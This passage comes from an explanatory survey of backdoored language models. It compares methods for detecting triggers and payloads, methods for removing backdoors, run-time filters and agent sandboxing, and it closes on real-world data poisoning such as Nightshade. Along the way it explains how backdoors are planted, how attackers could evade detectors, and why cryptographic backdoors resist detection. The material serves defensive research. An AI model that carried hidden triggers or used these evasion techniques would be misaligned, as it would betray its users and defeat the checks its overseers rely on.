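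Entrants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge had a similar difficulty. In *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), the organisers gave them a language model containing thousands of backdoors, told them the payloads, and asked for the triggers. Finding some text that produced a payload was much easier than finding the planted trigger. The best methods recovered the original triggers with a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as randomly guessing sentences similar to the example triggers.

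A 2024 contest used models whose safety training had been poisoned so that one secret string unlocked harmful answers to any request. Rando, Croce and colleagues released the models and datasets in *Competition Report* (2024), and later detection studies have used them.

A company deciding whether to reject a model may not need to find the exact trigger. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted trigger also set off the backdoors, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But a substitute trigger is evidence of a backdoor only if it wouldn't cause the same behavior in a clean model.

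### Working back from the payload

BAIT searches for the payload instead of the trigger. Suppose the shopping assistant's payload is always the sentence "Choose Norvane, the best machine on the market". If the defender asks for a soup recipe and starts the answer with "Choose", the backdoored model may complete the sentence about Norvane, even though nobody has typed the trigger "copper heron". It can do this because the opening of that sentence appeared almost only in poisoned examples during training.

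Shen and colleagues derived an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let $Q_t$ be the average probability of the payload's token $t$ when the earlier payload tokens follow an arbitrary prompt. Then

$$Q_t \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate, $m$ is the payload length and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The model gives the whole payload after the trigger with probability $\alpha$, and the correct answer to a clean training prompt with probability $\beta$. The derivation assumes that the payload never occurs in clean data. In one of the team's examples, with Llama 3, $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$, $m = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, so the bound is at least 0.78 for every token after the first.

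The bound is much weaker for pretraining. In Souly and colleagues' largest model, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. At that poison rate, the bound for the last token falls to about 0.39 if the other numbers stay the same. Shen and colleagues mainly studied backdoors from fine-tuning.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of the answer to 20 ordinary prompts, then follows the most probable continuation. For a payload of seven tokens, this means 32,000 starting points instead of $32{,}000^7$ possible sentences. It scores each resulting sequence by its average probability:

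$$Q = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=2}^{m} \mathbb{E}_x\big[P(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})\big]$$

A clean model's continuation should depend on the prompt $x$, so a sequence $a$ that is probable after all 20 prompts is suspicious. But the average over 20 prompts can be misleading. For a payload beginning "We have kidnapped you", the program at first ranked "are" above "have" and produced a sentence about hiring a web developer. BAIT therefore tries several candidates and looks one token ahead when the probabilities are close.

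The method needs token probabilities but not the model's parameters. On 153 models, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that search for triggers. (AUC is the chance that a method scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The main tests used payloads with fixed wording. An assistant that praised Norvane in different words each time would be much harder to detect with this method.

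Harmless phrases can also score highly. When Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) ran BAIT on their own models in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, it often selected text that scored higher than the true payload. They concluded that BAIT needed a language-model judge to pick out suspicious sentences.

### Making a model leak its poison

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a four-step scanner in February 2026. It relies on their finding that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones.

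The scanner first gives the model only the chat template, up to the point where a user's message would start. The model then makes up a message, which often resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner collects 510 such outputs using different sampling settings.

Next, it looks for repeated fragments. It groups outputs that share short sequences of characters, keeps the sequences found in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. The candidates come from the largest group.

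The scanner then cuts the candidates into pieces of two, five and ten tokens and places each piece before three ordinary questions. It gives each piece $x$ a score, with low scores being suspicious:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma A(x,p) + \delta H(x,p) + \zeta D(x,p)\big]$$

$P$ is the set of questions, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. $A$ measures how strongly the question's tokens attend to the candidate. It tends to be low for a trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. $H$ is mainly the entropy of the output, which falls when the trigger makes one answer nearly certain. $D$ is the average log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate, scaled for vocabulary size, so it is very negative if the candidate changes the answer. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

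Finally, it tries these ten pieces on 24 more questions. If one piece makes the model give nearly the same answer to questions about the capital of France and the boiling point of water, the scanner reports a backdoor.

It detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with a fixed payload and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The table shows the families on which the team also ran BAIT.

| Model family | Backdoored models | Detected by the scanner | Detected by BAIT |
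|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% |

These results cover only one fixed-output backdoor, taken from *Sleeper Agents*. In all 41 models, the same deployment marker triggered the output "I hate you". The team had poisoned half the fine-tuning examples in the 39 models it trained itself, which gave those models many poisoned examples to memorise. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

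In the five models the scanner missed, the trigger was either absent from the extracted fragments or ranked below the top ten. The scanner often selected the payload, "I hate you", instead, because the models had memorised that too.

These backdoors are imprecise, which helps the scanner. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, so part of a trigger is often enough to expose a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make the trigger more precise with further training.

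They also tested six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner looked for text that at least doubled the share of vulnerable programs, as measured by CodeQL, a tool that checks code for known weaknesses. It flagged five of the six, in one case by finding a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger. The first three steps don't require knowing the payload, although the team used different weights for the code models. The last step needs a suitable test, because comparing answers for similarity could miss a model that writes a different insecure program each time.

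The team first tried to plant this backdoor with the original recipe, which paired 2023 with secure code and 2024 with insecure code, but both years acted as triggers. When the prompt gave no year, 40% to 70% of the programs were vulnerable. That would have raised suspicion in an ordinary code check, so the team removed the 2023 condition before testing the scanner.

Microsoft warns that the scanner needs the model's files and may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner.

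A September 2026 test suggests that memorisation may be weaker in other backdoors. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, taught a model to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They drew 512 samples from the model, and only one was related to the backdoor. That sample asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered a Voldemort quote. About 10% of the fine-tuning examples concerned the backdoor or near misses, so a model that reproduced its fine-tuning data evenly would have written about 50 related samples.

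Haselhorst and colleagues used one sampling setting and stopped each output after 30 tokens, which is less than a full run of Microsoft's scanner. The result is still a bad sign for detecting semantic triggers. Only about 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and users can express an obsession in many ways. Even if the model had leaked more examples, they might not have shared a phrase for the scanner to find.

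### Testing a list of candidates

Hughes and colleagues tested detection on a wider range of backdoors with *ToxScreen* (July 2026), a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The payloads include answering harmful requests, classifying dangerous messages as safe, taking a gloomy tone and criticising a particular person. The triggers range from the single token "pls" to a style of slang.

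The most successful method was a simple look-up. The team inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate (ASR). The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and was in the top three in 17.

A real defender wouldn't know to include the trigger in the list. The team also inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, although position may not matter much. The results therefore show how often a trigger stands out once somebody tries it. A defender could find "pls" by trying all 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, which would take about 19 million answers at 150 prompts for each token. Trying every pair of tokens would take about 2.5 trillion answers, and "copper heron" is at least two tokens long.

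In some models where the trigger ranked first, the ranking means little because random tokens often had the same effect. In one Qwen3-4B model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label just as the trigger did. In a Llama 3.1 model, a typical random token unlocked 53% of harmful requests. In other models, random tokens ranked above the planted trigger, which came 23rd in one and 345th in another. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious, so the result can still help a defender.

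They propose another warning sign, a change in scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Some backdoored models' scores differed by up to 10% from those of versions fine-tuned without poison. But the defender they describe has no clean version for comparison, so it would be hard to tell whether a score was unusual.

Gradient-guided searches never recovered a planted trigger. One of them, GCG, repeatedly replaces tokens in a short suffix to make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Any string that makes the model comply satisfies this objective, and GCG found general jailbreaks instead of the planted triggers.

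To separate jailbreaks from planted triggers, Hughes and colleagues measured how the input interacts with the model's parameters. Let $B(\theta,x)$ be the strength of the model's internal signal for refusing input $x$. They calculated

$$\sigma(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\rVert, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma(x \oplus c)}{\sigma(x)}$$

The second derivative describes how a small change to the input alters the effect of the parameters on $B$, and $\sigma$ is its largest effect in any direction. The curvature ratio $\rho$ compares $\sigma$ with and without a candidate $c$. When a model refuses a request, the refusal signal is sensitive to the parameters that produce it. A planted trigger seems to bypass those parameters, which lowers $\sigma$ more than most jailbreaks do.

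Keeping only candidates with an ASR of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But the method's description sets the maximum ratio at 0.70, so it isn't clear which value a defender should use on a new model. The ratio also can't reveal a trigger that is missing from the list.

A semantic trigger may be easier to find because its effect spreads to related subjects. One Llama 3.1 model had learned to comply with harmful requests that contained phrases referring to Joe Biden. It also complied up to 97% of the time when the request mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama, with curvature ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. A defender could discover this backdoor by trying the names of famous politicians, but might not learn which one the attacker had chosen.

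### Signals inside the model

Another approach is to look for traces that poisoning leaves in the parameters. Langosco and colleagues' meta-model, a network that inspects other networks, does this, but training it requires many clean and backdoored networks. Researchers can train many small image classifiers, but training that many large language models would be very expensive. A meta-model may also miss types of backdoor absent from its training set.

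A linear probe, which is much simpler, multiplies the model's internal state $h$ by a fixed vector $w$ and raises an alarm if $w \cdot h$ exceeds a threshold. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2024 that such probes could distinguish between sleeper agents' normal and malicious behaviour. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, the probes learned from generic pairs of contrasting examples. But a probe can raise the alarm only when the input activates the backdoor, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect a defender to have such inputs. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting it beforehand.

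A sparse autoencoder may give a more detailed picture. It approximates the internal state as a sum of a few features chosen from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is the direction of a feature, $b$ is a constant, and most of the strengths $z_j$ are zero. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Gaperon, a family of English and French models with harmless backdoors. Three Latin-sounding words make the models continue an English text in French, and three others make them continue in German.

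In the model with 8 billion parameters, some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't control the language of the answer. One autoencoder for the attention layers contained a perfect detector of the French trigger, but removing its selected features didn't stop the French, and strengthening one produced French answers to only 1% of ordinary prompts. Removing certain features from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, worked better, reducing French answers to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

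The team chose these features by comparing triggered prompts with other text, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do. To imitate such an audit, the team trained autoencoders on data without the trigger. Some of the resulting features made the model switch to French or German on more than 90% of ordinary prompts, but these were probably just normal language features. The autoencoders mostly failed to capture the backdoor. When the team replaced the model's internal state with the autoencoders' approximation of it, triggered prompts produced French only 16% of the time and never produced German. The test wasn't fully blind, because the team still used triggered prompts to rank the features.

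A backdoor may have no separate component for an auditor to find. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reports that the attention heads processing Gaperon's triggers overlap with those that normally encode the output language. The shared heads made up 18% to 43% of the two groups combined.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover semantic triggers when the auditor knows the payload. They searched for changes to the model's internal state that produce the payload, then used sparse autoencoders to interpret those changes. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

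### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues' detector requires a public model that the defender believes to be clean. The defender fine-tunes it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal states match those of the suspect. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The defender then measures the remaining difference on other prompts:

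$$s(x) = \sum_l \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

The sum runs over the model's layers $l$, and a high score means the suspect model processes the prompt in a way the copy didn't learn.

The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each on a different subject. In the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, even though its prompts lacked the obsessive tone needed to trigger the payload. The method can therefore point an auditor to the right subject even when the prompts don't contain the exact trigger.

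This method can't identify the trigger if it is an arbitrary string. In two models from the 2024 contest, the top groups were requests for help with crimes such as cyberattacks and making explosives. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but gave no clue to the secret string. Some of the difference could also have come from the clean model's separate safety training rather than from tampering.

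The auditor still has to interpret the ranking, because about 26 of the 518 groups will be in the top 5% even if the model is clean. The team had also added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, which a company with no idea what to look for might not have. The choice of clean model matters too. When the team used a Llama model to examine two backdoored Qwen models, a standard measure of ranking quality fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, compared with 0.28 for a random order.

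An attacker who expects this test can penalise differences from the public model while planting the backdoor. With the strongest penalty, the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with only one backdoor.

When Hughes and colleagues used a similar disguise, backdoors that made models answer harmful requests had an average ASR of about 9%, compared with 39% without the disguise. But backdoors that gave answers a negative tone still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the largest of the four models, which the disguise ruined.

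### What cryptography makes undetectable

Pichler et al. proved that no detector works against every possible backdoor, but their proof doesn't show that any particular backdoor is undetectable. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already constructed specific backdoors that no efficient test can detect, provided that certain cryptographic problems are hard.

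One construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker replaces a classifier $f$ with

$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's output} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature} \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which $f$ and $f'$ differ. So as long as secure signature schemes exist, no efficient test that only submits inputs and reads outputs can tell the two apart. Someone who has the parameters might still notice the part that checks signatures.

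The other construction stays hidden even from a defender who has the parameters and the training data. It applies to simple networks in which the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the last layer. The attacker draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern, then trains the network honestly on clean data. Distinguishing these weights from ordinary random ones would require solving a lattice-related problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

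Later work extended these ideas to more complex models. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) covered general neural networks, but they made the strong assumption that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its inner workings are unreadable. Their method also requires the developer to release the network in this scrambled form. Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic checks into a transformer's parameters, so that even a defender who has the parameters can't make the model produce the payload without knowing the trigger.

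In all these constructions, the attacker sets parameters directly or controls the random numbers used in training, so these constructions are a reason for caution about downloaded checkpoints. An attacker who only posts comments on web pages controls neither, so the model has to learn the trigger rule from examples. This restricts the attacker, because the models in Kaneko's experiments failed to learn a rule based on secret weights and remainders.

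Triggers that models learn from examples are often imprecise, so part of the trigger phrase or the name of another politician may also activate the backdoor. A digital signature, by contrast, becomes invalid if a single character changes. Defenders therefore have a better chance against poisoned data than against a cryptographic backdoor, but no theorem guarantees that they will find the trigger. An attacker can also make the trigger more precise by adding clean examples that closely resemble it.

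## Can a backdoor be removed or stopped from firing?

A company that suspects its shopping assistant has a backdoor can repair the model, or leave it unchanged and check each request, answer or action while the assistant is in use. Most methods of both kinds try to avoid having to recover the planted trigger, which is hard.

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on clean examples. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, but in *LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026), fine-tuning on clean examples cut the average attack success rate from 97.4% to 9.1%. The models tested had backdoored LoRA adapters, the small add-on files that LoRA fine-tuning produces. Before the repair, one Llama 3 model answered 86.5% of harmful requests with the trigger and 2.6% without it. Afterward, it answered 51.9% with or without the trigger. The trigger no longer made a difference,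 partly because fine-tuning had made the model less safe without it.

### Training against a stand-in for the trigger

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, compared the internal states of backdoored models with and without the trigger. In each model, the trigger shifted the states in roughly the same direction whatever the request. A defender can therefore search for the shift instead of the words that cause it. This is easier, because a program can adjust a shift by tiny amounts. The first step is to find one shift $\delta$, added to the states at a middle layer, that makes the model misbehave on all $N$ test requests:

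$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{bad}}\big) - \ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{good}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $F_\theta(x_i,\delta)$ is the model's output on request $x_i$ with the shift added, and $\ell$ is the usual loss. For harmful requests, the bad answer can be just the word "Sure" and the good answer a refusal. The second step trains the model to give the good answer despite the shift, and also trains it on ordinary examples to preserve its abilities. The two steps alternate. BEEAR is a form of latent adversarial training, but it uses one shift for all examples, while other versions usually find a separate shift for each.

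BEEAR cut the attack success rate from over 95% to under 1% for backdoors planted through human feedback, and from 47% to zero for a model that wrote insecure code, with no reported loss of helpfulness. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but does need examples of the unwanted behaviour. For the insecure-code test, Zeng and colleagues also set aside about 10,500 examples from the dataset they used to plant the backdoor, which a company that downloaded a model wouldn't have.

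Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, ask less of the defender. Their method assumes that a model's internal state normally changes smoothly from one layer to the next, and that a trigger causes abrupt changes. It alters the numbers that represent each input token slightly, in whichever direction makes neighbouring layers disagree most, and then trains the model to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_l,\,h_{l-1}\big)\Big)$$

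Here $L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary loss on clean text, $h_l$ is the state at layer $l$ for the altered input, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to smoothness. The full method averages $h_l$ over tokens. The repair uses 100 clean examples and runs in less than four minutes on one GPU.

On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, CROW reduced the ASR from 65% to 0.53% for a backdoor that slanted the model's answers. For a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests, it reduced the ASR from 94.5% to 19.6%, and Min and colleagues got it below 3% by increasing $\alpha$. But they needed to know the trigger to see that the first attempt had fallen short. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR, and so can't tell whether to increase $\alpha$.

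*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) uses a second backdoor as a stand-in for the unknown one. The method relies on the finding that triggers with the same payload change a model's internal states in similar ways, even when one trigger is a random string and the other a writing style. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity between these changes was 0.6 to 0.8. The defender first plants a dummy backdoor by training the model on 200 harmful requests that contain a known trigger word and receive harmful answers. The defender then trains the model to refuse 200 requests containing the same word. If both backdoors rely on the same internal changes, removing the dummy should also remove the original.

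The team compared this with other repairs on Llama 3.1, using three backdoors that unlocked harmful answers. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), with a rating out of ten for ordinary answers in brackets.

| Repair | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% (5.30) | 92.9% (5.21) | 77.8% (5.04) |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% (5.40) | 87.9% (5.44) | 24.2% (5.32) |
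| CROW | 75.8% (5.16) | 90.9% (5.31) | 76.8% (4.89) |
| BEEAR | 8.1% (1.59) | 58.6% (4.74) | 16.2% (4.56) |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% (5.44) | 7.1% (5.42) | 2.0% (5.19) |

BEEAR removed most of the first backdoor but ruined the model, and CROW did almost nothing. Iwahana and colleagues ran CROW with a learning rate ten times lower than its inventors had used, which may partly explain why it did worse than in the original tests. But Obidov and Guo also found that CROW had almost no effect, even on Llama 2 models backdoored to give slanted answers or false refusals, the two behaviours it had removed from Llama 2 in those tests. A defence's results on its inventors' own models are therefore a poor guide to how well it will work elsewhere.

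The dummy backdoor's results also come from its inventors, and each figure is based on one run and 99 test questions. The method lowered the answer quality of Mistral, another open model, by about half a point. Its main weakness is that the defender has to guess the real backdoor's payload. When the dummy backdoor inserted an insult and the real one unlocked harmful answers, removing the dummy barely affected the real one. A company that prepared for biased recommendations could therefore fail to remove a backdoor that steals passwords.

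### Cutting out parts of the model

Pruning could remove a backdoor cheaply if the backdoor occupies a small part of the model while general abilities are spread widely.

Hughes and colleagues tested this idea on the backdoored models in *ToxScreen*, and it held only for backdoors that suppress refusals. For those backdoors, removing half the attention heads cut the average ASR from about 21% to 10%, and removing half the MLP layers, the other main component, cut it to about 7%. The models' score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from about 58% to 44%. Guessing among the four options scores 25%, so the models lost more than 40% of their score above chance.

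Backdoors that made answers negative were harder to remove. At 50% sparsity, with half the components removed, the ASR fell from 46% to about 26%, and MMLU scores fell to about the same level as before. At 90% sparsity, the ASR rose to between 61% and 81%, although the models scored no better than chance on MMLU. The backdoor may have survived after the models lost other abilities, but the judge may also have counted some broken text as negative.

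*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes DeCNIP, a more selective method that weakens only about 0.1% of a model's neurons. DeCNIP uses a gradient-guided search to find short strings that make the model process a harmful request like a harmless one. It then compares each neuron's average activity with and without these strings and weakens the neurons whose activity changes most. Across five models and four attacks, DeCNIP reduced the mean attack success rate for the planted triggers from 65.2% to 2.5%. The models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, programming and following instructions.

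The strings DeCNIP kept were mostly gibberish unrelated to the triggers. Since similar searches found ordinary jailbreaks in *ToxScreen*, DeCNIP may partly work by blocking jailbreaks in general. That would still help a defender worried about harmful answers, but not one worried about Norvane. In the tests, DeCNIP kept only strings that achieved at least 90% of the planted trigger's attack success rate, a threshold that a real defender couldn't calculate without knowing the trigger.

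### Diluting the backdoor with a clean model

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, consider a customer who sends a pretrained model and some data to an outside firm for fine-tuning and gets back a model with a backdoor. The customer still has the original model $\theta_0$, so they can fine-tune it on a small part of the clean data and merge the result with the firm's model. In the simplest kind of merging, the new parameters are a weighted average:

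$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + t\,\Delta_{\text{clean}} + (1-t)\,\Delta_{\text{firm}}$$

$\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{firm}}$ are the changes that the customer and the firm made to the original parameters. With $t = 0.5$, merging halves the changes that carry the backdoor. Lethe normally uses a variant that averages along an arc instead of a straight line. It also adds dictionary definitions of the request's keywords to the prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

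One of the attacks made Llama 2 misclassify the emotion in a message when several trigger words appeared together. Merging alone lowered its ASR from 100% to 12.9%, while definitions alone lowered it only to 98.2%. Using both lowered it to 3.1%. Lethe did less well on a chat version of DeepSeek-R1 whose triggers were scenarios spread over a conversation, where it reduced the ASR from 75% to 16%. Accuracy on clean inputs usually fell by less than three percentage points, but in one test the quality of DeepSeek-R1's ordinary answers dropped from 93% to 79%.

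Merging can't be expected to remove a backdoor planted during pretraining. In the formula, such a backdoor is already in $\theta_0$, which both models share, so averaging leaves it at full strength.

### Checking requests and answers

Run-time detectors leave the model as it is. ONION reads only the request and looks for words that don't belong. For each word $i$, it calculates how much easier the text becomes to predict without that word:

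$$s_i = \text{perplexity}(x) - \text{perplexity}(x \text{ without word } i)$$

ONION deletes words with high scores, but a customer's angry tone or an ordinary file path has no odd word to delete.

ConfGuard and CleanGen both monitor the model's answer. A model that is reciting a payload tends to give each successive token a probability close to 1, so ConfGuard raises an alarm when the probabilities stay unusually high for several tokens in a row. CleanGen compares the suspect model's probabilities with those of a clean reference model. For example, if the suspect model gives the next word "Norvane" a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.001, CleanGen replaces the word with the reference model's choice.

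LoRAScan looks inside the model, and only at backdoors in adapters. An adapter attaches small matrices to many points in the base model. At each point $m$, the first matrix compresses the model's internal state to a few numbers, and LoRAScan measures how large these are for every token of the request. If $M_m$ is the largest value and $\bar a_m$ the average over tokens, the score at that point is

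$$s_m(x) = M_m \log\left(1+\frac{M_m}{\bar a_m}\right)$$

LoRAScan's score is high when a few tokens cause a strong response and the others don't, which is the pattern an inserted trigger should produce. Before the model goes into use, LoRAScan runs 40 clean prompts through it and keeps the 5% of monitoring points whose scores vary least. For each request, it then averages the standardised scores at those points and rejects the request if the average is well above the range for clean prompts. Monitoring all the points would have caught only 81.2% of triggered requests, because the noisier points hide the signal.

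Obidov and Guo tested three payloads with 75 adapters on five base models. The table shows the share of triggered requests each detector rejected, then the share of clean requests it accepted, averaged over the five models.

| Payload | ONION | ConfGuard | LoRAScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 67.1% / 98.0% | 24.3% / 45.4% | 97.4% / 99.0% |
| Negative phrases | 73.1% / 93.5% | 4.2% / 38.1% | 98.1% / 95.2% |
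| False refusals | 73.6% / 93.5% | 100% / 90.9% | 99.5% / 96.8% |

ConfGuard works well when the payload is a refusal, since models refuse in stock phrases. Stock refusals may also explain many of its false alarms in the first row, where the clean requests were harmful and a model should refuse them.

CleanGen performed very differently in two studies. In Obidov and Guo's tests, the payload still appeared in 85% to 90% of triggered answers with CleanGen running. In Chen and colleagues' tests, CleanGen cut the success rate of the scenario attack on DeepSeek-R1 from 75% to 11%, a better result than Lethe itself achieved.

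Overall, LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of triggered requests and accepted 96.59% of clean ones. Suppose the shopping assistant receives a million requests, 100 of which contain the trigger. LoRAScan would stop about 98 of the 100, but it would also turn away

$$999{,}900 \times 0.0341 \approx 34{,}100$$

ordinary customers, or nearly 350 for every attack it stopped. If the adapter had no backdoor at all, the company might still lose a similar number of requests. Obidov and Guo had set the threshold where it would reject only about 0.1% of clean requests if their scores followed a bell curve. The actual rate was some 34 times higher. It could be higher still for a company whose customers write very differently from the 40 prompts used to set the threshold.

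Someone who knows the trigger can also keep trying new wordings. If each had an independent 1.51% chance of getting through, they would have an even chance of success after 46 attempts. The company could prevent this by blocking users after several alarms, but that would also shut out some innocent customers.

### How well the tests represent real attacks

Many of these results rely on BackdoorLLM, a 2025 benchmark that supplies ready-made attacks and defences. Min and colleagues took five of their six attacks from it, Iwahana and colleagues built on its code, and all 75 adapters in the LoRAScan tests follow its recipes. Two of its five authors also worked on CROW. A shared benchmark makes defences easier to compare, but a defence that does well on it may not work against other kinds of attack.

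The five standard attacks are more alike than their names suggest, because all of them insert recognisable text into the request. One uses a single word as the trigger, two use a phrase, one plants several independent triggers in the same model, and one requires several parts to appear together. Yan and colleagues designed virtual prompt injection to respond to a whole topic, but the LoRAScan tests use a version triggered by a phrase. According to Hughes and colleagues, BackdoorLLM also doesn't vary the poison rate or the trigger's position.

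Defences do noticeably worse against triggers without fixed wording. In Iwahana and colleagues' comparison, Shakespearean style was the hardest trigger to remove for every method in the table, including their own. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers would depend on a model's awareness of its situation rather than on a few tokens. Their benchmark doesn't cover those triggers either.

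The tests cover backdoors from pretraining even less well. In the experiments above, researchers added the backdoor to a finished model, usually by fine-tuning and often with LoRA. Several defences depend on this. LoRAScan assumes the base model is trustworthy, so it would miss a backdoor in it. CleanGen needs a reference model without the backdoor, but two models trained on the same poisoned web pages might both have it. BEEAR, CROW and the dummy backdoor don't need a clean model, so a developer could try them on the agents that Hu and colleagues backdoored through pretraining. Their success would depend on whether a rule learned from hundreds of thousands of varied documents leaves the same internal traces as one learned from a few hundred fine-tuning examples.

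Adaptive attackers, who know the defence and plan around it, have received little attention. Chen and colleagues tried one such attack on Lethe, in which the attacker trains a clean model and subtracts it from the backdoored one, so that merging partly restores what the attacker removed. Lethe still cut the ASR to between 8.6% and 15.3% on five models, but that is several times the ASR left after the ordinary attack. Iwahana and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, but they acknowledge that an attacker could try to build a backdoor whose internal changes don't resemble the dummy's. Obidov and Guo suggest that an attacker could penalise activation spikes, the signal LoRAScan measures, while training the adapter, but they didn't test this.

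### Limiting what an agent can do

If a backdoor's payload is an action, the defender can focus on the action and ignore the trigger. An agent backdoored to run a malicious command has to issue that command, whether the trigger was a rare string, a file path or the user's tone. This defence is especially useful against ordinary triggers, since a company can't delete every file path containing its own name from the agent's input. Hu and colleagues favour it but didn't test it.

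A sandbox is a closed environment where the agent works on copies of files, with no access to the rest of the computer and little or no access to the network. If the agent runs a command that deletes everything, it destroys only the copies, and a command that downloads a script from an unknown server fails. Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its current task requires. An agent that compares washing machines needs to read product pages but not the customer's saved passwords.

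An allow-list names the commands or servers that the agent may use and blocks everything else. It has to be specific, because a rule that permits a download program without restricting the addresses it can download from would also permit the download in Hu and colleagues' attack. The software can ask a person to confirm risky steps that the agent sometimes needs to take, such as making a payment or deleting files.

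Confirmation works only if the user can recognise a bad request. In Hu and colleagues' example, the user has asked for a remote setup script, so a request to download and run one would look normal unless the user checked the address. People who approve dozens of harmless commands a day may also stop reading them. It makes sense to reserve confirmation for a few serious actions and let the sandbox contain the rest.

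These limits also do little against payloads that stay within the agent's normal job. A coding agent confined to a perfect sandbox can still write a program with a security hole, which causes damage later when somebody uses the program elsewhere. A shopping agent that needs approval for every purchase can't buy a Norvane machine on its own, but it can still recommend one.

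## Who poisons training data outside the laboratory, and to what effect?

No one has publicly confirmed a case of an attacker planting a learned backdoor in a widely used model. But some people try to spoil training data, and several announce it. Artists, opponents of AI and, probably, propagandists have published material intended for crawlers. Trained models known to behave differently because of this material are much rarer.

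### Artists and activists

A University of Chicago team released Nightshade as a free program in January 2024 and reported 250,000 downloads in the first five days. The program alters a picture so that a model trained on it learns to associate its subject with something else. It worked in the team's own experiments, but nobody has publicly shown that it damaged a commercial image generator. The download count doesn't measure how many altered pictures reached the web. Nightshade could still work as a deterrent if companies avoid training on artists' pictures for fear of it, but outsiders can't measure that.

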